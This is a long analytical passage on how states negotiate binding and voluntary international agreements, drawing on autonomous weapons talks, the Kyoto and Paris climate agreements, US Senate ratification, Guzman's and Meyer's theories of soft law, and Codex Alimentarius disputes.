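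By this argument, the outcome should match what the least willing state can accept, and it did. It went further than the United States had offered in one respect, since the experts must report in 2028, while the American timetable called for a first version by the end of 2029 and a report in 2031. The opponents may have given up little by conceding this, because the experts must adopt the 2028 report by consensus, including any recommendation on whether the text should become a binding protocol. Russia or the United States can therefore block that recommendation as well.

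Whether this counts as a retreat depends on the starting point. The result was a step back from the binding aim in Schialer's draft, but the 128 parties had never adopted that draft or any other binding aim together. Their 2023 mandate had left the legal status open. Compared with that mandate, they moved forward, from listing the elements of an instrument to writing one. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

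A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so the United States and Russia could have let the others negotiate one and stayed out. Their veto also let them stop other states from making a rule in that forum. They probably valued that power because a protocol also affects states that don't join it. Campaigners would cite the protocol against them, allies that joined might refuse to take part in operations that broke it, and courts might eventually treat parts of it as customary law.

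### Dubai, where the majority pressed on

Governments met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the ITU's 1988 telecommunication treaty. The ITU's rules allow votes, but its Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, had promised to work by consensus. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the ITU to have some role in internet matters, while the United States and most of its allies wanted to keep it out.

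Late in the second week, the chair asked delegations to show their view of a resolution on the internet, then declared it adopted. Delegates disagreed over whether they had just voted. The next day Iran called a formal vote on a preamble sentence about states' right of access to international telecommunication services, and the sentence passed 77 to 33. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada soon announced they would not sign the treaty. On 14 December, 89 states signed and 55 did not. The 55 included Japan, India, France and Germany, though some said only that they had to consult their capitals.

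In the worked example, a majority that accepts a split at least gets a strict rule, but the majority in Dubai did not get one. The new clauses asked states to "endeavour" to keep networks secure and to limit bulk unsolicited messages. The resolution on the internet was not binding, and the sentence in the preamble created no specific duty. The new regulations took effect in 2015 among the states that accepted them, and the 1988 version still governs their dealings with states that did not.

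Dubai also exposes a weakness in the argument, which places all states on one scale from lax to strict. The governments that refused to sign objected to the ITU gaining a role in internet policy, not to strict standards for telephone networks, so a milder version of the same clauses might not have satisfied them. A group of states can reject a text that requires almost nothing of them if they think the wrong body is issuing it.

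### Treaties made outside the consensus forum

Ambitious states can also move the negotiation somewhere else. Campaigners point to the landmine ban as the model. In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its protocol on mines and banned the use of anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, but did not ban all anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in little more than a year to sign a complete ban. States that accepted the aim negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds majority. The United States took part but withdrew after the others refused the exceptions it asked for, including one for its mines in Korea. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

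Governments have left a consensus forum in a similar way several times since:

| Treaty | How it escaped the veto | Major states outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban (1997) | Canada invited the willing; two-thirds voting | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions ban (2008) | Norway invited the willing after the CCW declined to open treaty talks | United States, Russia, China, India |
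| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | The General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus | Russia, India; the United States signed and never ratified |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | A UN conference adopted it by 122 votes to 1 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

The nuclear ban is the extreme case in the worked example. It is the strictest of the four, but the states that accepted it hold no nuclear weapons, so its score is zero unless it changes the behaviour of outsiders. The Arms Trade Treaty is nearer the other end of the range. The three states that blocked it were not among the leading arms exporters, and several leading exporters, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, ratified it. Moving the vote to the General Assembly therefore did little to weaken the treaty.

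The landmine ban falls between the two. Many of its parties had stockpiles, and together they have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The large military powers stayed out, but for years few governments openly used mines. This suggests the treaty had some influence on non-members, although several armies were also losing interest in mines for military reasons. That influence has not stopped Russia from laying mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

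A treaty on autonomous weapons made by this route would probably look more like the landmine ban than the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five states that voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. All four have advanced military technology. There are no public figures for their share of autonomous weapons, and the 83% break-even point in the example is not an estimate. But the example shows that defenders of the treaty route have to argue either that the willing states hold a good part of the technology or that the treaty would restrain the outsiders too.

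Voluntary texts are an easier way around the veto, since a government that dislikes one can decline to sign it, as some have done with declarations at AI summits. The text doesn't depend on that government's ratification, and the signatories lose little by going ahead without it.

### The case for keeping everyone in the room

The main defence of consensus is that a rule for weapons does little without the states that build them. Japan argued in a May 2024 submission to the UN that rule-making by consensus is essential to making rules effective in a severe security environment, and that all the states concerned need to take part, including those with the most advanced technology. It asked for "effective rules", not legally binding ones. 日本時事新聞 adds that a protocol would bind Japan but not North Korea, Russia and China if they did not join it. The five withdrawals from the landmine treaty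 give this argument some support, because those governments left when a neighbour that had never joined became a direct threat.

This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the reluctant states changing their positions over time, and so far they have done so slowly. After thirteen years of talks in which all the main military powers took part, no party to the CCW has a new legal duty concerning autonomous weapons. Armies have meanwhile used such weapons, and the Løvold report on the seven-state proposal mentions civilian deaths linked to them in Ukraine. A state that benefits from delay has good reason to keep attending talks where it can block each decision, so its attendance is poor evidence that it is willing to compromise.

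The worked example assumes that if states fail to agree, there is no rule. But if the ambitious states can credibly threaten to leave and write their own rule, the reluctant state has to compare the consensus text with a stricter treaty written without it, which its allies may join. It may then accept a stricter text than it otherwise would.

The history of cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, provides some evidence of this. In 2006 the United States saw no need for a new treaty on them, and the CCW did not start treaty negotiations. Norway then began separate talks, which led to the ban adopted in Dublin in May 2008. By 2007, with those talks under way, the United States supported negotiations in the CCW. In 2011 it joined Russia and China in backing a draft CCW protocol that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. All three had moved from no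 binding rule to a weak one after others went ahead without them, though they may also have wanted a text that would compete with the stricter ban.

The draft failed in November 2011, and this time the ambitious states blocked it. About fifty governments, many of them parties to the Dublin treaty, rejected a text that would have given legal cover to newer weapons. They preferred no protocol to a weak one, which shows that ambitious states do not always settle for what they can get.

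## Ratification at home: from Kyoto to Paris

How far a government can go in a negotiation often depends on what people at home will accept. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a game that each government plays on two levels at once. Its negotiators try to reach a deal with foreign governments and also have to get it past domestic groups, which may include legislators, ministries, trade unions or an army. Every country has to approve the same text, so a legislature that amends it has in effect rejected it, unless the other countries accept the amendment.

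Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Negotiators can succeed only if the win-sets overlap. Suppose countries A and B have to divide emission cuts of 100 units. A's legislature will approve up to 60 for A, and B's will approve up to 70 for B, so A must take at least 30. Any deal that gives A between 30 and 60 can pass in both countries. If A then requires a two-thirds vote instead of a simple majority, and the deciding legislator will accept at most 40, the range shrinks to between 30 and 40, which favours A. If that legislator will accept at most 25, no deal is possible.

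A strict approval rule can therefore help a country's negotiators. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the American secretary of state warned Panama several times that at least 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. But the rule also makes other governments warier, because a president may sign a treaty and then fail to get it approved. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating.

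### How the Senate's rule affects other countries' texts

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that American lawyers use the word "treaty" only for agreements that go through this process. An agreement can therefore be a treaty under international law without being one in the American sense.

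Majorities in both houses of Congress can also approve an agreement, or the president can accept it alone if its obligations fall within authority he already has. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, lists three kinds of climate obligation that could meet this test: procedural duties such as reporting, duties that the Senate had already approved in an earlier treaty, and duties that matched existing US law. A text with no legal force needs no vote. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States has joined more than 90% of its international agreements without the Senate's two-thirds vote.

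A president who cannot get 67 votes can therefore change a commitment's legal form without changing its content. Because all parties adopt the same text, governments that would have accepted a binding rule also get the softer one. In *Interaction between Hard Law and Soft Law in United Nations Law-Making*, Boyle lists avoiding ratification among the reasons states choose voluntary instruments, and adds that states may also escape democratic accountability for the policy.

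### Kyoto and the Senate's advance warning

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) was a treaty, but it gave developed countries only a non-binding aim for their emissions. The US Senate approved it that year. In 1995 governments meeting in Berlin agreed to negotiate a stronger instrument, with no new commitments for developing countries. The United States called for "legally binding" targets in July 1996, and a large majority of governments endorsed that aim for the talks at a meeting in Geneva soon afterwards.

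Before the talks were over, the U.S. Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd–Hagel resolution after its two main sponsors. Under the resolution, the United States should not sign any climate agreement that mandated new emission limits for developed countries unless it also mandated "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period, or any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The official *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators not voting. The resolution had no legal force, but it showed that a treaty on the Berlin terms would fall far short of 67 votes.

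Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on those terms that December. It set binding targets for developed countries and none for developing countries, with a compliance committee to enforce the targets. President Clinton signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. When the protocol took effect in 2005, its targets covered about a quarter of global emissions.

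Kyoto is an odd case of involuntary defection, since the other governments had had more than four months' notice of the Senate's position. It looks more like two win-sets that did not overlap, followed by a signature anyway. The resolution objected to who would be bound, and it did not object to binding targets as such. But China and India refused such targets for themselves, which left few possibilities:

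| Whose targets bind | Byrd–Hagel's first condition | China and India | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed countries only | Not met | Accept | Kyoto, without the United States |
| All large emitters | Met | Refuse | No agreement |
| Nobody | Does not apply | Accept | Copenhagen and Paris |

### Copenhagen, Durban and Paris

Kyoto's first round of targets ran out in 2012, and relatively few countries were willing to accept a second. In 2007 governments opened talks in Bali on what should follow, without specifying its legal form. The 2009 Copenhagen conference disappointed the many people who had hoped for a treaty. It produced the Copenhagen Accord, a political agreement under which governments announced their own pledges. This was a retreat from the aim of 1996 and the Kyoto targets, but not from the Bali mandate, which had set no binding aim.

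The European Union and small island states still wanted a treaty. At Durban in 2011, more than 36 hours after the conference was due to end, governments agreed to negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". The third option had no settled meaning, and India could argue that it allowed something less than a treaty.

By early 2015 most negotiators assumed that the new agreement would be a treaty, and they argued mainly over the national emission plans, officially called nationally determined contributions. The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted that December, requires each party to:

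- prepare and maintain a plan that it "intends to achieve", and submit a new one every five years;
- supply the information that others need to understand the plan;
- report its emissions and its progress regularly, and submit to expert review.

The Paris Agreement requires parties to pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" their plans' objectives, which largely repeats the 1992 convention. It does not require any party to carry out its plan. The European Union had proposed a duty to "implement" the plans, which would have required parties to act but not to reach a given figure. The United States thought this was too close to a duty to reach the figure.

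Compared with Kyoto, the agreement is a case of dilution. Compared with Copenhagen it is a partial hardening, because reporting became a legal duty.

### One word in Article 4.4

On the afternoon of 12 December 2015, after the French hosts had released their final draft, American lawyers found a problem in Article 4.4. It stated that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets", while the next sentence used "should" for developing countries.

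In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a legal obligation and "should" a recommendation. Lederman (2015) explains in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* that the American delegation apparently thought "shall" would require the approval of two thirds of the Senate or of majorities in both houses, which Republicans controlled. The president could not rely on the Senate's earlier approval of the 1992 convention because it contained no duty to take on emission targets. The State Department had also told the chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee in October that it was not seeking binding targets.

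John Kerry, the secretary of state, insisted on "should" instead of "shall" and said that President Obama could not otherwise support the agreement. The French reportedly warned that reopening the text might unravel the deal, because India and others wanted changes too. *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* (Friedman, 2015) gives an eyewitness account of diplomats settling the wording in two huddles on the conference floor, one between Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, China's chief negotiator. Shortly after seven in the evening, a clerk read out the change in a list of typographical corrections, and at 7:26 Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, declared the agreement adopted.

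The word "shall" was probably a mistake. Kerry pointed out that every earlier draft had used different wording, which other delegations could check, and Bodansky, who attended the conference, also calls it an error. But Gurdial Singh Nijar of Malaysia, who spoke for a group of developing countries that included India, complained that "shall" had been a red line for his side and that the Americans got what they wanted.

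The word would have changed little about what developed countries had to do. Rajamani, in *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, notes that they had already pledged such targets. But it would have changed who in Washington had to agree. Obama accepted the agreement in August 2016 without a vote in Congress.

### How much of the retreat the Senate explains

The Senate alone cannot explain why the Paris targets are voluntary. Rajamani, who advised the UN's drafting team, reports that China and India joined the United States in strenuously opposing a duty to achieve the plans. Neither China nor India has anything like the Senate's two-thirds rule, since India's cabinet can ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament and the Communist Party controls the body that ratifies treaties in China. Both governments were worried about limits on their economic development. At Durban, the United States was among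 the countries that wanted a new legal agreement, while India was the last to hold out against one.

The European Union is the opposite kind of counterexample, because it and each of its member states had to ratify the agreement under their own procedures, yet it wanted the strongest text of any large emitter. A legislature is an obstacle only if enough of its members oppose the content. Putnam allows for this by making the win-set depend on domestic preferences as well as voting rules. He also counts ministries and interest groups as ratifiers, so his theory could cover China too. But if any domestic reluctance counts as a ratification problem, the theory no longer distinguishes the Senate's rule from a government's unwillingness to be bound.

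Abolishing the two-thirds rule would therefore probably not have produced binding targets, because China and India would still have refused them. Even if both had agreed, the Senate of 2015 might have rejected the treaty.

Article 4.4 is better evidence for the ratification argument, because China and India had no reason to object to a "shall" that applied only to rich countries, and the group that included India wanted to keep it. American law explains why the article says "should" instead. It also helps to explain why the duty to finance poorer countries is only "in continuation of" existing obligations. Rajamani adds that the text is called an "Agreement" and not a "Protocol" in deference to American sensitivities, though Bodansky thinks some states may have wanted to avoid suggesting that it ranked below the convention.

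It is harder to know whether Obama's negotiators would have accepted binding targets if the Senate had allowed them. They also argued that such targets would discourage states from joining or lead them to offer less. Negotiators who held that view would have had good reason to blame the Senate anyway, so the public documents would look the same whether or not the Senate was the deciding obstacle.

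### What the softer form bought

More than 180 states had submitted plans by the start of the Paris conference, and 175 parties signed the agreement on the first day they could. It took effect in less than a year, while Kyoto had taken more than seven. In *Paris Agreement*, Bodansky (2021) attributes this nearly universal acceptance to the mixture of binding and non-binding provisions and to states' freedom to set their own targets.

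The number of members is a poor measure, though, because Kyoto also had more than 190 parties, most of them without targets. The share of emissions covered by a target is a better measure. That share was about a quarter under Kyoto, whereas under Paris every large emitter had a plan. China and India had rejected binding targets, so softer ones were very likely necessary to achieve this. Broad membership doesn't always require soft targets, since nearly every state has accepted binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, but no comparable offer was made in climate talks.

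Critics reply that the plans are too weak. When governments adopted the agreement, they acknowledged that their first plans would lead to emissions of about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, while keeping warming below 2 °C would require reducing emissions to 40 billion. They were supposed to close the gap with stronger plans every five years. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that warming would still reach 2.3 to 2.5 °C this century if governments carried out their latest plans in full. Most governments also missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new plans, a binding requirement of the agreement.

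These figures show that the agreement has not met its goal, but they do not show that binding targets would have done better. Canada had a binding target under Kyoto and withdrew in 2011, when it was on course to miss it. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* argues that the voluntary targets probably reduce compliance, but describes the studies that compare binding and voluntary commitments as equivocal. Bodansky reached a similar view in 2016.

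### The American withdrawals

Because Obama accepted the Paris Agreement alone, his successors could reverse the decision alone:

| Commitment | How the United States accepted it | Period in force for the United States | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | President alone, 2016 | November 2016 to November 2020 | President Trump |
| Paris Agreement | President alone, 2021 | February 2021 to January 2026 | President Trump |
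| UNFCCC | Two thirds of the Senate, 1992 | March 1994 to February 2027 | President Trump |

The executive commitment lasted four years the first time and almost five the second, and each time it ended after the presidency changed parties. It lasted that long partly because the agreement barred withdrawal for three years after taking effect and requires a year's notice, so the first exit took up most of a presidential term. In January 2025 Trump ordered that the second exit be treated as immediate, but the UN's legal notice, *United States of America* (2025), dates it to 27 January 2026. That left the United States outside the agreement along with Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to a Harvard Law School timeline.

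The convention is a better test of whether Senate approval makes a commitment last, and the result so far is not encouraging. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from it and from 65 other bodies. His memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, relies on the president's authority alone. A second UN notice, *United States of America* (2026), records that the United States gave formal notification on 27 February and that the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The Constitution does not specify how to leave a treaty, and when senators challenged a similar withdrawal in 1979, the Supreme Court declined to decide. The commitment did last more than thirty years, but the convention required little of the United States, and no earlier president had tried to leave.

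The United States failed to report its emissions in 2025, even though the convention still legally required it to.

The order also covered the IPCC, which has no treaty to leave, so a government withdraws by no longer attending sessions, nominating authors or contributing money. American officials had already stayed away from the March 2025 session, their first absence since the panel was founded. Carbon Brief calculates that the United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the panel. American scientists still take part through universities, with travel money from charities.

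Senate approval may matter most for a future president who wants to return. Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 by sending a letter and waiting thirty days, but only parties to the convention can join the agreement. Some American law professors argue that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so a president could rejoin the convention without a new vote. No court has ruled on this. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on the climate talks, believes the Senate would have to vote again. If so, rejoining the Paris Agreement would first require the two-thirds majority that its negotiators had worked to avoid.

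## Why governments promise less when the promise binds

Most governments can ratify a treaty more easily than an American president can, yet they also sign voluntary texts. One explanation, which legal scholars borrowed from the economics of contracts, is that a voluntary text can leave every signatory better off than a binding one.

Companies nearly always make important deals enforceable so that each can rely on the other. Guzman and Meyer (2010) remark in *International Soft Law* that it would be surprising to see General Motors sign a legally unenforceable document with its major suppliers. Governments routinely sign such documents with each other. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022), a study of American practice, draws on two databases that together hold more than 3,000 non-binding agreements.

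### Legal form and depth

In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Raustiala (2005) distinguishes what an agreement requires, whether it is legally binding, and how the parties review compliance. Negotiators bargain over all three at once, so they can exchange a concession on one for a concession on another. A government that refuses a demanding commitment in a treaty may accept the same commitment in a voluntary text, or it may accept the treaty once other governments have weakened the commitment.

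In May 2002 the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Both presidents had already announced deep cuts, and the White House described the treaty as codifying them. The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire.

The Basel Accord of 1988, on how much capital banks should hold against losses, was voluntary but demanding. The committee of bank supervisors that wrote it has no legal authority over any country and never intended its conclusions to have legal force. Under the accord, international banks were to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, and some large banks had to raise money or lend less to comply.

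If depth and legal form trade off in this way, reformers who insist on a treaty may get less than they would from a voluntary text. Guzman and Meyer agree with Raustiala that this happens often, because a state that gives up the binding form should be able to get a stronger text in exchange. Raustiala thinks campaigners insist on treaties anyway, partly because they believe treaties work better and partly because treaty-making is more public and gives them more chances to influence it. Guzman and Meyer doubt that experienced lobby groups would keep making the same mistake.

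Making an agreement voluntary leads a government to accept deeper commitments only if its objection was to being bound. The OECD's AI Principles, for example, are voluntary but still shallow.

The depth of an agreement also differs between its parties. Raustiala expects powerful states to shape commitments to their liking, so weaker states have to change more. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property required substantial new laws in most developing countries and little change in the United States or Europe.

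### Sanctions that nobody collects

When a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay damages. The other side gains what the company loses, so the prospect of damages does not reduce the total value of the deal. Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, argues that states often choose weak forms of agreement because sanctions on a state rarely transfer its loss to the other side in this way.

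If Russia broke an arms agreement with the United States, other governments would trust Russia less and offer it less in later negotiations, but the United States would receive no compensation. Trade retaliation hurts both sides, because a state that raises tariffs also hurts its own consumers. Binding terms, a tribunal and inspections make violations less likely, but when a violation happens anyway, they increase losses that benefit no one.

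Guzman gives the example of two countries with an environmental agreement. Each gains 5 if both comply and nothing if both break it. He assumes that without a tribunal they comply half the time, so each expects 2.5. A tribunal raises compliance to 60%, but a country that loses a case suffers a reputational loss of 2. Each then expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, so both are better off without the tribunal. At 70% compliance, each would expect 2.9 and both would want the tribunal. They benefit from it only if it raises compliance above about 64%.

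By the same reasoning, the severity of a violation also matters. Suppose a binding form cuts the chance of a violation from 0.3 to 0.2 but raises the violator's own loss from 1 to 6. The parties' expected loss is the chance of a violation multiplied by the sum of the net harm and the violator's own loss.

| Net harm per violation | Expected loss, voluntary | Expected loss, binding | Better form |
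|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9 | 0.2 × (2 + 6) = 1.6 | Voluntary |
| 9 | 0.3 × (9 + 1) = 3.0 | 0.2 × (9 + 6) = 3.0 | Equal |
| 20 | 0.3 × (20 + 1) = 6.3 | 0.2 × (20 + 6) = 5.2 | Binding |

The binding form raises the expected loss from sanctions by 0.9, from 0.3 to 1.2. It also lowers the chance of a violation by 0.1, which is worth a tenth of the harm a violation would do. The binding form is therefore worthwhile only if that harm exceeds 9.

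If the violator paid its 1 or 6 to the injured state, the payment would cancel out between the two states. With a net harm of 2, the expected loss would be 0.6 for the voluntary text and 0.4 for the binding one, and the binding text would have the lower expected loss at any level of harm. The model therefore favors the voluntary text only if the violator does not compensate the injured state.

Governments have more reason to make an agreement binding when the possible harm is severe, which fits their use of treaties to ban chemical weapons and limit the spread of nuclear ones. But the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by an informal exchange of promises, one of them secret, although the possible harm was as severe as any. They needed an answer within days, and each could watch what the other did and respond. Severe harm is also a reason to choose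 a treaty only if governments expect the treaty to prevent some violations. If it would prevent none, its heavier sanctions do damage without any benefit.

Governments may also choose a voluntary text when a binding one would be better for the world, because they count only the harm to themselves. Suppose a violation does harm of 20, of which 14 falls on countries that did not sign. The signatories count only the remaining 6, so their expected loss is 2.1 under the voluntary text and 2.4 under the binding one. They choose the voluntary text, though the table shows that the binding one does better when the full harm of 20 is counted. This matters for any technology whose accidents can cross borders.

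Guzman acknowledges a gap in his argument. States could write payments into their treaties but almost never do, and he can only guess why. He suggests that money may deter governments poorly, or that paying and accepting it may be too awkward politically. He concedes that a leader who retaliates may gain popularity at home, which would make the sanction less wasteful than he assumes. The theory is also hard to test, because a government that never meant to comply would prefer the voluntary text too.

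### Why binding texts get weaker terms

Guzman applies the same logic to the content of agreements. In his example, the best terms for a deal between the United States and India on call centres are worth 100 to the two countries together. But there is a 50% chance that the United States will break the deal under domestic pressure, causing a reputational loss of 30, so the expected value is 85. Weaker terms worth 95, with a 10% chance of violation, have an expected value of 92. The two governments therefore choose the weaker terms, even though both would prefer the original ones if both complied.

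Guzman doesn't compare this with a voluntary version of the full terms. Suppose that version raised the chance of violation to 60% but cut the reputational cost to 10.

| Version | Value if everyone complies | Chance of violation | Cost to the violator | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full terms, binding | 100 | 50% | 30 | 85 |
| Weaker terms, binding | 95 | 10% | 30 | 92 |
| Full terms, voluntary | 100 | 60% | 10 | 94 |

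On these figures the deep voluntary text is the best of the three, which illustrates Raustiala's point. But if the two countries also lost 20 in cooperation from each violation, the expected values would be 75, 90 and 82, and the diluted treaty would be best. The choice between retreating to a voluntary text and diluting a treaty therefore depends on how much damage a broken promise does, which negotiators usually have to guess.

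### Four explanations for voluntary texts

Guzman and Meyer call this argument about sanctions "loss avoidance." They think no single theory covers every voluntary text, so they add three more.

Sometimes states only need to coordinate on a common practice, and none of them gains by departing from it. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, for example, 27 maritime authorities use common procedures to inspect foreign ships for safety and pollution. A treaty would add little, and officials who know the subject can agree on a voluntary text without the clearances that a binding one needs. Guzman and Meyer admit that this explanation doesn't predict which form states will choose, since either would work.

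Under the delegation theory, a voluntary text lets the states with the strongest interest in a subject change the rules by openly departing from them. This theory applies most directly to fast-changing technology.

International common law consists of the non-binding interpretations of binding rules that courts and international organisations issue. States that want a stricter rule can accept a vague treaty that everyone will sign and set up a body to interpret it. The least willing state can block a strict treaty, but it has less control over how the body later interprets a vague one. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Tasmania's laws against gay sex violated the main treaty on civil and political rights. A year later it criticised similar laws in parts of the United States, even though the United States had never accepted its authority to hear individual complaints.

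Only the loss avoidance and delegation explanations help explain the retreat, because they give governments that could have had a treaty a reason to prefer something weaker. The coordination explanation applies where little is at stake, and the international common law explanation applies only where there is a binding treaty to interpret.

### Rules for a subject that keeps changing

Meyer (2008), in *Soft Law As Delegation*, developed the delegation theory before the joint article. A treaty normally changes only if all its parties agree, so each can hold up an improvement or demand a price for it. Meyer argues that a voluntary text avoids this, because a state can depart from the old rule at a lower cost and others can follow it. Guzman and Meyer expect governments to choose voluntary texts for this reason when three conditions hold:

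- they do not know whether today's rule will still suit them later;
- they doubt that they could renegotiate it;
- one state, or a small group with similar views, can lead the change, so that rival versions do not multiply.

The main example is nuclear trade with India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, coordinates its members' export controls through non-binding guidelines. These ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted the required international safeguards. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a nuclear deal with India without first asking the group, and Congress changed American law to allow it. Many of the group's 45 members objected, but in September 2008 the group allowed the trade.

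This shows that a powerful state can rewrite a voluntary rule. It is weaker evidence that the rule improved, and supporters and critics of the India deal still dispute whether it did. Guzman and Meyer accept that other states may go along with a change that leaves them worse off if the leader makes clear that it won't return to the old rule. Meyer describes the choice as one between efficiency and the equality of states. A government that expects to follow rather than lead therefore has a reason to want a treaty.

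Others argue more simply that voluntary texts suit an uncertain world because they are flexible. Guzman rejected this argument in 2003 because, although a state likes flexibility in its own promises, the same flexibility makes every other state's promises less reliable. He also thinks states should not fear the risk of any single commitment, because they have so many that the risks average out. That holds for an ordinary trade or fisheries rule, but it is less convincing for a rule whose failure could be catastrophic, because gains elsewhere would not make up for the loss.

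Governments can also write treaties that are easy to change. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind every party without fresh ratification. The parties have used this power repeatedly as scientists learned more and industry found substitutes. A similar procedure would solve much of the problem that supporters of soft law describe in a field like frontier AI, where a technical threshold may be out of date within a year. But governments would have to agree in advance to be bound by rules they may later vote against. A government that cites uncertainty when it refuses a treaty may actually be unwilling to give up control over which rules bind it.

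### Codex Alimentarius before and after 1995

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies set up in the early 1960s, shows what can happen when a voluntary standard acquires legal weight. The Commission writes standards for food, including limits on pesticide and drug residues. Governments could formally accept a standard, but many never did, and they could ignore any they disliked.

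In January 1995 the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health took effect. It requires members to base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist, and names Codex as the source of those standards. A country's rule is presumed lawful if it follows a Codex standard, but a country that wants stricter protection has to justify it scientifically. Codex standards remained voluntary, but if a country ignored one, that could now help a trading partner win a case against it.

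The first dispute was over beef hormones. The European Union had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, which American farmers used widely. The Codex Alimentarius Commission declined to adopt residue limits for the hormones in 1991, but adopted them in July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement took effect. The vote was 33 to 29, with seven abstentions.

The United States and Canada then challenged the European ban at the WTO. In 1997 the panel that heard the case held that it did not matter whether Codex had adopted a standard by consensus or by a narrow majority. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body corrected the panel on another point, holding that a rule can be based on a standard without conforming to it, because requiring conformity would turn voluntary standards into binding ones. The European Union still lost because it had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment,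 so the Codex vote strengthened the complaint but did not decide the case.

The outcome fits Guzman's description of sanctions. The European Union kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States raised tariffs on European goods worth about $117 million a year. American buyers paid more for the goods, European producers lost sales, and American cattle farmers gained nothing. In 2009 the two sides agreed to replace the tariffs with a larger duty-free quota for American beef from untreated cattle, which benefited the injured side.

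In July 2012 the Commission voted on residue limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Its scientific advisers had proposed the limits, but members had been deadlocked since 2008, with the United States in favour and the European Union and China among the opponents. The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. The European Union and China kept their bans, and within months Russia began refusing meat that came without proof it was free of the additive.

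Shaffer and Pollack, whose main case is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food, argue that linking a voluntary regime to a binding one can harden the voluntary one. Governments then bargain more strategically, and the forum loses some of the benefits of sharing information and persuading others. The ractopamine dispute fits this argument, since governments spent four years fighting over limits that none of them had to adopt.

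The years before 1995 are an imperfect comparison, however. Codex members were already divided over hormones in 1991, when trade negotiators had drafted much of the new agreement, and Codex still adopts most of its standards without a vote. The link to the WTO probably hardened disputes over the few standards that affect large export markets and changed little for the rest.

Codex is a warning to those who favour soft form. The link left its standards voluntary but made departing from them more consequential, which governments had not expected when they let earlier standards pass. A cautious government may now resist even a voluntary text if it expects others to attach consequences to it later.

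### Whether treaties change conduct

These arguments depend on the assumption that states are more likely to comply with binding commitments. Guzman takes this as given, as do Guzman and Meyer. Researchers have found it hard to confirm, mainly because states choose which treaties to join.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied to scholars who had observed that states keep most treaties without much enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters little. They accepted the observation but argued that compliance is often high because governments write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Suppose that 90 of 100 treaties require nothing new and every party keeps them, while half of the parties break the other ten. Compliance is then 95%, but that figure does not show whether states would keep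 a demanding treaty without enforcement.

The paper makes a theoretical argument supported by cases from arms control, trade and the environment, so it does not estimate how many treaties are shallow. Its central claim is that governments are more tempted to cheat on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger enforcement. If that is right, weakly enforced treaties will usually contain weakened commitments.

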